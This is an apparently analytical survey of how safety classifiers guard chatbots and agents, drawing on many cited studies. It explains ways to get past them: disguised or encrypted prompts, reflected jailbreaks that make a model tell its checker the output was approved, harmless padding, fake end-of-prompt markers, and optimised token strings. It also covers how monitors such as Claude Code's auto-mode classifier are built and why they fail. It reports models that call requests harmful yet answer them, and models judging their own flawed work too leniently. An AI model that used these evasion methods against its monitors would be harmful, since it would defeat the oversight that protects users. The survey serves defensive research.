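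Ball and colleagues prove that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this result by presenting it as true of any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues call the models in their proof contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

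A real chatbot would have to be able to solve the puzzle. Without tools, it would need to carry out a very long exact calculation, and GPT-5.1 couldn't even undo a scrambled alphabet when given step-by-step instructions. With a tool for running programs, it could do the calculation, but the tool's input and output would pass through the operator's system, where a classifier could read them. Much simpler puzzles can get past a weak filter, though. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers got disguised requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, whose models could decode them.

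Even when a disguised prompt gets past the filter, the response may reveal the hidden request. In the proof about prompts, the model answers that request in plain language, which a response classifier could catch. To evade the response classifier too, the attacker would need the model to encode its answer, which usually makes the answer worse.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for these limits in practice. They gave several kinds of filter increasing computing budgets, and the rate of harmful responses fell at first, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harmful responses by keywords. Some of the remaining "harm" could be harmless text that contains those keywords, and a keyword search would also miss harm expressed in neutral language.

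All these theorems are about the worst case, which matters because attackers look for it. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the probability that a use is an attack, σ is the probability that an attack gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the minimum damage from such an output. The formula doesn't include the filter's average error on ordinary traffic, so a low average error doesn't show that the filter stops attacks. The theorems don't give a value for σ, so the operator has to estimate it by red teaming.

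A 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, leads to similar advice. The proof, described in NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, but it doesn't help attackers find the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates and limits on the damage from a successful attack, to make new attacks too expensive to find.

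### What is left for an equally capable pair classifier

Most of these limits depend on the filter having less text or less computing power than the generating model. A pair classifier as capable as the generating model, with as much time to run, avoids several of them.

| Theoretical limit | What the filter reads | Does it apply to an equally capable pair classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can judge every program | Prompt, response or both | Only if texts can have unlimited length |
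| Any response could be in code | Response | No |
| Harm comes from combining permitted exchanges | One exchange at a time | Yes |
| The prompt hides a puzzle that takes too long to open | Prompt | No |
| The prompt is in a code whose key the model holds | Prompt | Yes, unless the classifier has the key or the response reveals the harm |
| Only the outside world can reveal the harm | Prompt and response | Yes |

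A classifier with as much computing time as the generating model can solve the hidden puzzle. More generally, if it also has the same text and knowledge, it can work out whatever the generating model works out from the prompt, if necessary by repeating the same computation.

A classifier as capable as the generating model may not need to read the response, because it can understand any request that the generating model can, and block it. This matters when the response is encrypted. With some forms of encryption, the key that encodes a message can't decode it, so even a classifier given the whole prompt could be unable to read the answer.

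This shows only that such a classifier *could* recognise the request. It would still need training to apply its rules to disguised requests.

It would also cost about as much to run as the generating model. Anthropic's pair classifier is smaller than the model it guards, so there may be prompts that the model can decode but the classifier can't. A probe could be a cheaper way to detect those prompts. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because they only cover filters without access to the model's internals.

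## Can the response mislead the classifier that reads it?

A classifier can understand every word of a response and still give the wrong verdict if some of those words are there to influence it. A user can get such words into the response by asking the generating model to write them. In the volcano example, the prompt could ask the chatbot to end its instructions by claiming that a safety reviewer has approved them. A response classifier would read that claim even if it never saw the prompt. This is a reflected jailbreak, in which a prompt makes the generating model write text that misleads the model checking it.

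*AutoDefense* filters responses partly because a malicious user has no direct access to them. Reflected jailbreaks weaken that argument but don't refute it, because the generating model has to give the forbidden answer and reproduce the attacker's text accurately enough for it to work, and either step can fail. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the response is more exposed, since it sees the attacker's own words as well as whatever the generating model passes on.

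### A checker that its readers broke

The simplest version of the problem appeared in a system that checked only prompts. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, a December 2022 blog post from Aligned AI, proposed having a second language model screen each prompt before ChatGPT answered it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman tested the idea with a second call to ChatGPT, so the checker had its own context but the same weights as the model it protected. They told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts it would see. They then pasted in the user's prompt and asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation. If it answered no, the user would get an error message.

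The checker caught the jailbreaks that Armstrong and Gorman tried, but they gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week. They also gave a 70% chance that some variant would be useful for AI systems below superhuman level.

Readers soon reported in the comments that they had broken the checker. Most of their attempts made part of the user's prompt look like the end of the prompt, or like part of the checker's own instructions. The post's author replied that the checker had been right to approve some of these prompts, because ChatGPT gave no dangerous answer to them. Other readers reported prompts that passed the checker and produced harmful text.

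The checker was also too strict. It rejected all four harmless prompts that one reader tried, including a request for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old. Another reader edited the checker's instructions, replacing Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" and removing the request for an explanation. That version accepted the few harmless prompts the reader tried and still rejected the malicious ones.

These two failures probably had different causes. The warning about hackers made the checker flag too much, and attackers got past it because it couldn't reliably distinguish its instructions from the text it was judging. Making the checker stricter would have caused more of the first failure without fixing the second.

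Armstrong, Gorman and others returned to the idea two years later in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Their checker reasons before it answers, and it judges each prompt 5 or 25 times, depending on the underlying model. If it finds the prompt dangerous in more than a third of those judgments, the system blocks it. The system caught at least 99.5% of harmful prompts with random misspellings and capital letters, and blocked at most one of 250 ordinary prompts.

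Armstrong and colleagues argue that an attacker faces conflicting demands, because the prompt must be clear to the generating model but obscure to the checker. This is a good argument about scrambled text, but it doesn't apply to text addressed to the checker, which works only if the checker can interpret it. The results show that the checker can avoid needless refusals, but they provide little evidence that it is hard to mislead, because none of the test prompts had been optimised against it.

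### Blocking help with bombs and nothing else

Wang and colleagues ran a much harder test in 2024, trying to stop a model from helping people make bombs while leaving its other abilities unchanged. This should be easier than enforcing a developer's whole usage policy. They counted an attack as successful only if the response added accurate technical detail that was missing from the prompt, went well beyond an encyclopedia's description, and was enough for a schoolchild to build a lethal device.

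The attackers had "grey-box" access. They knew the instructions given to the generating model and to each classifier, and could see the probabilities these models assigned to their most likely next tokens, but they didn't have the weights. Users of a commercial chatbot normally have less access, so a defence that survived the test would probably work in practice, and one that failed might still stop many real attackers.

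The researchers graded the responses themselves instead of using an automated grader, and at least two of them had to agree on borderline cases. They couldn't read every response, so they chose which ones to check by counting suspicious words, and may have missed some successful attacks.

Training did not stop the generating models from giving forbidden help on one overlooked subtopic. The team tested seven safety-trained models and three versions of GPT-3.5 with extra training against jailbreaks, and all ten gave this help in 10% to 100% of attempts.

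They then tested five existing classifiers. Two were versions of Llama Guard 2, a pair classifier, one with shorter instructions and one with longer instructions. The other three were response classifiers from HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark: a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, and GPT-4o with instructions but no special training. The team's own pair classifier, CoT-4o, also used GPT-4o but worked through a checklist before giving a verdict.

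To compare the classifiers, the team lowered each one's threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak they had found. They then measured the percentage of requests it would refuse from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives these refusal rates. They counted a classifier as broken if its rate was above 5%.

| Classifier | 321 existing jailbreaks | Automatically refined prompts | Overlooked subtopic | Text addressed to the classifier | Optimised string of tokens |
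|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| CoT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

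Every defence failed against at least one attack. GPT-4o, the most capable of the five existing classifiers, failed completely against text addressed to the classifier, though it resisted the other attacks tested on it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capability creates new vulnerabilities. This is plausible because a model that is good at following instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. But the table is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller classifiers, since the attack succeeded against all five. The measure also depends entirely on the harmful response with the lowest score. If a classifier gives one harmful response a score of zero, the threshold must fall to zero and the refusal rate rises to 100%, however well the classifier did on the rest.

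GPT-4o's ability also helped it detect disguised answers. It was the only one of the five existing classifiers that caught the forbidden answers the team generated in many other languages. An operator who switched to a weaker classifier to avoid manipulation would lose some of this ability.

CoT-4o was not misled by the text addressed to it, but it failed on one of the 321 existing jailbreaks, where the response opened with a refusal and then gave the instructions. Because CoT-4o outputs only yes or no, it has no threshold to lower, and the only way to catch the missed response would be to refuse everything. Under this scoring rule, one failure therefore scores as badly as 321. The failure still matters, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and this one worked consistently.

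CoT-4o's results in the other columns also need some caution. The team inferred the result for the optimised string from a cheaper version built on GPT-3.5, without testing the string on CoT-4o itself. They also say in an appendix that their classifier is still vulnerable to injected instructions, although the table shows no successful attack of that kind. Before the final tests, they invited the public to attack the system and used the six successful attempts, out of more than 3,000, to improve the classifier's instructions.

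In these experiments, a reflected jailbreak against a response classifier required the attacker to get the generating model to copy the optimised string, 120 meaningless tokens, after its answer. GPT-3.5 tended to stop partway through, so the team needed a model as capable as GPT-4. More capable generating models may therefore be better at passing on an attacker's text.

### Misleading a classifier without giving it orders

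A response can mislead a classifier without containing any instructions. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses that people had already labelled. They altered the responses without removing the harmful content, then gave them to four open classifiers. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Original response | With an instruction to call it safe | With a long harmless answer after it | With harmless text before and after |
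|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 13B | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |

The direct instruction hardly worked. All four models had been fine-tuned to classify, which may have taught them to treat such instructions as part of the text they were classifying. Harmless padding worked much better, and WildGuard, the most accurate classifier on the original responses, classified every padded response as safe. A longer addition raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 94%.

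The classifiers also missed more harmful responses when the researchers had a language model rewrite the responses in the style of a story. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses the same labels as the originals. Nobody had designed the stories to fool a classifier, so an honest request for fiction could have the same effect.

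Eiras and colleagues edited the responses themselves, so they didn't show that a user could get a chatbot to produce them. Getting one to add padding or tell a story seems fairly easy, since both are ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues did use prompts to make the generating model write text addressed to the classifier. They tested the same HarmBench classifier, and their carefully formatted text misled it, even though the plain instruction in Eiras and colleagues' later study had no effect. A classifier's resistance to a crude command is therefore poor evidence that it would resist a well-designed one.

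A classifier can also mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, cites work on models that write false answers that only sound harmful. If a classifier flags these answers, the user loses nothing of value, but a researcher who uses the classifier to grade attacks will overestimate how often they succeed.

### Protecting the verdict

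If a classifier writes its verdict in words, an attacker can try to imitate or dictate them. The response classifier that Sharma and colleagues built avoids this because its value head outputs only a number for each token. That number still depends on the text, so padding or an unusual style could lower it.

Eiras and colleagues tested only classifiers that judge finished responses. Adding harmless text to the end would probably work less well against a streaming classifier, which can stop the response before that text appears. An attacker could still put the misleading text first.

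When a classifier answers in words, a strict parser can check the form of its answer. CoT-4o has to complete its checklist in a fixed structure, and the system blocks the exchange if any part is missing or out of place. An attack that distracts the classifier from its task is therefore more likely to cause a refusal than an approval. The parser can't help if an attack leads the classifier to complete the checklist in the right format but reach the wrong conclusion. It also causes harmless requests to be refused when the classifier makes a formatting mistake.

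Written reasoning has another advantage over a single score. An attacker who can see the score can change a string of tokens little by little, keeping the changes that lower it. Wang and colleagues found that this attack worked much less well on classifiers that reasoned first, perhaps because a small change to the text can lead to quite different reasoning. But operators can also hide the score, and users of a commercial chatbot normally learn only whether the system blocked them, which gives attackers much less information.

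### Marking where the untrusted text begins and ends

Readers fooled the 2022 checker by writing text that looked like its instructions. Armstrong and Gorman later suggested putting a new random sequence of characters before and after the user's prompt each time. An attacker who can't guess the sequence can't write a convincing end marker. The generating model can't write one either, as long as it never sees the sequence, so this also protects against reflected jailbreaks.

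CoT-4o uses random markers of this kind around both the prompt and the response. It also escapes the text by replacing the characters that form its markers with harmless equivalents. The system then capitalizes all letters and replaces ordinary spaces with a rarer kind. The classifier's instructions define anything in this format as material to judge. The first item on the classifier's checklist is whether the exchange contains an attempt to manipulate the moderation process.

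These measures protect the boundary between the instructions and the text, but they don't stop the text from being persuasive. One reader of the 2022 post also doubted that random markers would work against long prompts, because an attacker who knows the general format could repeat imitations of it until the model follows the pattern.

Changing the text can also destroy information that the classifier needs. CoT-4o is instructed to decode any Base64 it finds. But Base64 uses capital and small letters for different values, so nobody can reliably decode a Base64 answer once the system has capitalised it. The classifier might still block the answer because encoded text looks suspicious, but it would not be judging the content. Random markers and ordinary escaping avoid this problem because the original text can still be recovered.

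### Training on misleading examples

Markers and parsers are ways to control a model trained to follow instructions. A developer can also train the classifier to label such instructions. Sharma and colleagues first had outside red teamers attack classifiers that relied on instructions alone, and say they moved to fine-tuning partly because it let them fix weaknesses systematically.

They also used the prompt classifier to block attempts to get around the response classifier. This suits reflected jailbreaks well, because the attacker usually has to ask for the misleading text in the prompt. That request may be easier to recognise than the text itself, which may look natural in the response.

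None of these studies measures how much training on text addressed to the classifier helps by itself. Some indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuned classifiers with narrow outputs are less vulnerable to such text. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that got past Anthropic's first system by scattering the request or disguising the answer, and these attacks didn't depend on giving the classifier orders. Such orders may have rarely worked, or red teamers may just have found the other methods easier.

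### Hiding text from the classifier

The most direct protection is to remove the text that could mislead the classifier. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, a programming assistant that can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides whether the assistant may act without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the commands the assistant proposes to run. The system removes the assistant's prose, including its descriptions of the commands, and everything its tools return.

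Anthropic withholds the assistant's messages from the classifier because the assistant might argue that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it, and the classifier might believe this. It withholds tool results because they include web pages and files, where an outsider can plant instructions. Another safeguard scans those results before the assistant reads them.

Anthropic also tested letting the classifier read the assistant's prose and the tool results, and it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Keeping the user's messages was a compromise between missing dangerous actions and blocking requested ones.

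The final version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' assistants, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The classifier also lacks some information by design. If the assistant cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the assistant looked up the job's name or invented it.

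The protection isn't complete, because the assistant also writes the commands and could in principle include a program comment addressed to the classifier. When the assistant hands part of a task to a second assistant, the second assistant's classifier receives the first's instructions as user messages, which would make almost anything look authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs a check before the handover.

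A chatbot's operator can't copy this design unchanged. In Claude Code, the harm comes from an action, which the classifier can judge without the prose around it, but in a chat the prose itself may be the harmful content. Auto mode also mainly protects users from their assistant's mistakes, so its classifier can use their messages as evidence of what they want. A jailbreak classifier has to treat the user as a possible attacker, which makes the prompt the text most worth withholding from it.

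Hiding the prompt from the classifier would remove the key to any code that the prompt defines, and having that key is the main advantage of reading both texts together. It may also make the classifier miss more jailbreaks when there is no code. Armstrong and colleagues' checker blocked 760 of 1,000 successful jailbreaks when it read the responses, compared with 998 when it read the prompts. Part of this gap is probably due to the scrambled spelling, which made the prompts look suspicious but wouldn't necessarily appear in the responses. The checker may also have applied a more lenient standard of harm than the grader that selected the jailbreaks.

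Giving the classifier more context from sources the attacker doesn't control can reduce this tension. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. For a chatbot, similar facts might include an operator's record that the account belongs to a chemistry laboratory, though a record the user can edit would be no more trustworthy than the prompt.

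An operator can also run a pair classifier alongside a response classifier and block the exchange if either flags it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this combination, though they didn't use it in their red-teaming test. Misleading text in the prompt can't affect the response classifier unless the generating model repeats it. An attacker could still encode the answer so that the response classifier doesn't recognize it, but would then have to mislead the pair classifier in the same exchange. But the second classifier adds its own false positives. If each blocks 0.05% of traffic, together they could block up to 0.1%, so an operator with a fixed limit on refusals would have to raise at least one threshold, which would let some other attacks through.

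## Can the generating model check its own exchanges as well as a separate model can?

The generating model is usually the most capable model an operator has for interpreting an exchange. When it checks its own exchanges, it can interpret a disguised request about as well as it did when it answered, whereas a smaller classifier may miss the disguise. The operator also doesn't have to train, host and update a second system.

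One objection to self-checking is that a prompt that leads the model to produce a harmful answer may also lead it to classify that answer as safe. For example, if the model writes weapons instructions because the prompt presents them as part of a novel, the same story may lead it to approve them when it checks the exchange.

Another objection is that one set of weights has to be both helpful and strict. Sharma and colleagues got worse classifiers when they started from a finished chatbot. A separate model adapted from a chatbot can have the same problem. Young found two guard models answering harmful prompts instead of classifying them, and suggests that models trained from scratch as classifiers may be less prone to this.

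A new call to the same model can present the attacker's story as text to judge, which might be enough to stop the story from misleading the model. But resolving the conflict between helpfulness and strictness requires different weights, or at least an adapter.

### Ways for a model to check itself

Trained refusal involves the least separation, and it gives the operator no verdict to inspect and no threshold to adjust.

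OpenAI's deliberative alignment makes the decision more explicit by training a reasoning model to recall a written safety policy and work through the relevant rules before it answers. This gives the model a chance to decode a disguised request and consider whether the policy allows it. But the model reasons with the attacker's text in its context and before there is a response to check, so the method is more like a prompt classifier than a pair classifier.

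Self-Guard moves the judgement to the end by training the model to finish each response with a tag that labels it harmful or harmless. A simple program then withholds responses tagged harmful. The model can judge the whole exchange, as a pair classifier does, but the attacker's prompt is still in the context and could include an instruction to write a particular tag. The system also has to hold back the text until the tag arrives, so users can't read the response as the model writes it.

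A second call in a fresh context needs no extra training, but the weights are still those of a helpful chatbot.

An adapter such as LoRA-Guard adds weights trained only to classify, which the developer can retrain without changing the chatbot's answers. The adapter still does most of its computation with the generating model's weights, so it benefits from that model's ability to understand text but may miss the same jailbreaks. It also works with only one model, so a new version of the chatbot needs a new adapter.

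### A second call under attack

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested the second call against attacks that added strings of tokens to 100 harmful requests. An algorithm had optimised the strings to make the generating model comply. A checker then labelled the prompt, the response or both as safe or unsafe. The general models used as checkers were given instructions but no special training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the generating model was Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot.

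| Checker | Reads the prompt | Reads the response | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B itself | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | Not reported | 21% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 85% | 86% | 83% |

Vicuna checked its own exchanges about as well as any other model did. When Llama 2 checked its own exchanges, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 2% or less. The attack strings made these models give forbidden answers, but the same models could still classify the exchanges as harmful in a second call.

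The dedicated classifier did worse than the general models. Llama Guard 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, yet it let through 21% of the attacks when it read both the prompt and the response, compared with 1% for Llama 3. Brown and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made it less reliable on unnatural-looking text.

The scoring favours checking only the prompt, which has the best results in the table. An attack counted as successful if the checker approved the exchange and the response contained no refusal wording. A checker that read the response could therefore lose points for correctly approving one that rambled and gave no real help. A checker that read only the prompt couldn't lose points this way, because every prompt in the test was harmful.

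The prompt checkers may also have reacted to the strings instead of the requests. No general model flagged more than 2% of the harmless requests on their own, but with an optimised string added, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Vicuna flagged 91% even when the added string had not yet been optimised. A jailbreak in fluent English would contain no such string for the checker to detect.

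The self-check did much worse when the researchers optimised strings to mislead the generator and the checker together. In the worst case for checking the prompt alone, Vicuna complied with 61% of the harmful requests, and the check reduced that only to 59%. In the worst case for checking both the prompt and the response, Vicuna complied with 57%, and the check reduced that to 49%. These success rates were still well below 95%, mainly because strings that also had to mislead the checker were less effective on the generator.

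GPT-4 let through only 1% in the test where Vicuna let through 49%. The strings seem to have been optimised against Vicuna as the checker, so this doesn't show how GPT-4 would handle strings made for it. When the string was optimised another way, GPT-4 let through 10%. The comparison does show an advantage of using a separate model, since an attacker whose string works on the generator may need something else to get past the checker.

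Brown and colleagues also tried a reflected jailbreak, in which the prompt included an instruction for the generating model to copy a misleading string after its answer. When Vicuna checked only its responses, it complied with 67% of the requests and then approved all of those answers. When it also read the prompt, it complied with 80% but let through only 21%, probably because the prompt still contained the forbidden request in plain words. Reading the prompt exposes a checker to the attacker's text but can also help it detect the attack.

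These models are old, and meaningless strings are only one kind of attack. In the bomb-making tests by Wang and colleagues, also from 2024, the much more capable GPT-4o failed completely as a checker when attacked with text addressed to it.

### Models that call a request harmful and answer it anyway

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with six general chatbots. The title refers to the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The paper's benchmark, BELLS, classifies prompts by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or uses a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The chatbots received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

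The benchmark combines three measurements:

score = ¼ · (detection of direct requests) + ¼ · (detection of jailbreaks) + ½ · (1 − false-positive rate)

A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5. The headings of the paper's two detection columns seem to be swapped, since the figures headed "adversarial" match its separate results for direct requests. The table below switches them back.

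| Detector | Type | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
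| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Every general model beat every specialised one, but the two groups are less distinct than this ranking implies. NeMo is a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, so it isn't surprising that they miss harmful requests in plain language. The differences between Mistral Large, NeMo and Lakera Guard are well within the margins of error. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to help label the prompts.

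The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems and had more mixed results. The best specialised classifiers matched the best general models on ordinary harmful content. Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false positives, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

General models were still better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the median false-positive rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialised detectors. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. The specialised group contained only dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and injected instructions, not Qwen3Guard or Anthropic's classifiers, so we can't infer much from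 this result about large language models fine-tuned to judge harm.

Mariaccia and colleagues (2025) also asked each chatbot whether a prompt was harmful, and separately gave it the same prompt to answer. Its verdict conflicted with its behaviour on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large. They call this "metacognitive incoherence".

These percentages also include prompts that a model classified as harmless but refused, so the share it classified as harmful and then answered must be lower. Answering a harmful prompt also isn't always a failure, since the answer can be harmless. Even so, the finding suggests that these models often classify prompts as harmful but answer them anyway.

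This result supports using a separate call more than using separate weights, because both calls used the same weights and only the task changed. A system that first asked the generating model for a verdict could block many requests that the model would otherwise answer, without using a second model. The experiment doesn't show whether a second model would judge the requests any better.

A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, argued that self-monitoring would roughly double the computation required, and that prompted models often stretch to find some small harm in an innocent request. The commenter thought the benchmark's harmless prompts were too innocent to reveal this tendency. That concern seems fair, since Waibl and colleagues later found high false-positive rates on harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Training a classifier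 on harmless examples near the boundary with harmful ones, as Sharma and colleagues did, can reduce such mistakes, but it is harder to train a chatbot this way without affecting its answers.

### Leniency towards a model's own output

A model that checks its own exchanges also has to judge its own work fairly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and agents' actions for correctness or risk. They compared the ratings a model gave its own work in the same response, in a follow-up turn, and in a new conversation where the work appeared in the user's message.

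In one coding test, the researchers measured the probability that the model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one. The probability was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose most for faulty code, so the check became less reliable for the code it was meant to catch. The test closest to a jailbreak used planted instructions that had led the model to write insecure code. In one setting of that test, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

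The cause seems to be the structure of the conversation. When the researchers started a new conversation and told the model that it had written the code, its ratings hardly changed. Letting it reason more didn't consistently help either. The bias was usually much weaker when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the rating model's own. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples from other sources could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

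Self-Guard's tag matches the same-response arrangement, although training the model to write accurate tags might reduce the bias. Krishna and colleagues put the judging question at the end of the conversation, which matches the follow-up turn. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the material to a new context, which largely avoids the problem without a second set of weights.

The paper did not test jailbreaks, where the attacker's prompt may add to the model's leniency. It also cites earlier work in which models preferred text in their own style, and checking in a new context wouldn't necessarily remove that preference.

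Waibl and colleagues found by accident that familiarity can also raise a detector's score. A small Mistral model seemed to catch 97% of harmful prompts, partly because another Mistral model had written some of them. After the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, the score fell to 94%. The harmless prompts came from other sources, so the Mistral style was a clue to harm. A chatbot that checks its own responses wouldn't have this clue, because its harmless and harmful responses have the same style.

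### Do different models miss the same exchanges?

If a fresh context solves much of the problem, the remaining argument for a second model is that it will make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two checks miss the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checks' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the checks fail independently, ρ is 0 and the joint miss rate is p₁p₂. If they have equal miss rates and ρ is 1, the second check catches nothing that the first misses.

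Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often language models that decide whether to block an agent's actions miss the same harmful ones. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, and the test included 560 actions that should be blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions would both miss 1.1% if they failed independently. They both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Adding the second judge therefore halved the misses, whereas an independent one would have cut them by about 90%.

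Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent checks that would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges in the example are worth about 1.3 independent checks. Under a stricter scoring rule, which counts an escalation to a human as a miss, the six possible pairs were worth between 1.22 and 1.44. Three of those pairs combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model, so even judges from different companies were far from independent.

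Pairing a judge with fixed rules that search for patterns in the action worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Nobody in this study was trying to evade the checks, though. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and a jailbreak can be worded in many more ways than a harmful command.

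Larger studies of quiz questions also find that different models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

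Choosing a model from another company doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard but about seven on the larger one, where sharing an architecture added about eight more. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of the trend.

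Quiz questions have several wrong answers, and the 60% figure shows how often two models choose the same one when both are wrong. A safety check can miss an attack in only one way, so an operator needs to know how often both checks miss the same attack. The quiz results are a reason to expect shared weaknesses, but the operator would have to measure that rate on actual attacks.

Two checks can also fail together because some cases are hard for any model. Yang found that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how he measured difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B with prompts tailored to each one. The same harmful requests tended to succeed against different safeguards, but the overlap was about as large between two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model. If the difficulty of a request causes both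 failures, replacing one model with another won't necessarily help.

Most systems share some weaknesses. In *BELLS-O*, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the requests written as ASCII art, and the median general model caught 10%. A second general model would probably add little protection against this disguise.

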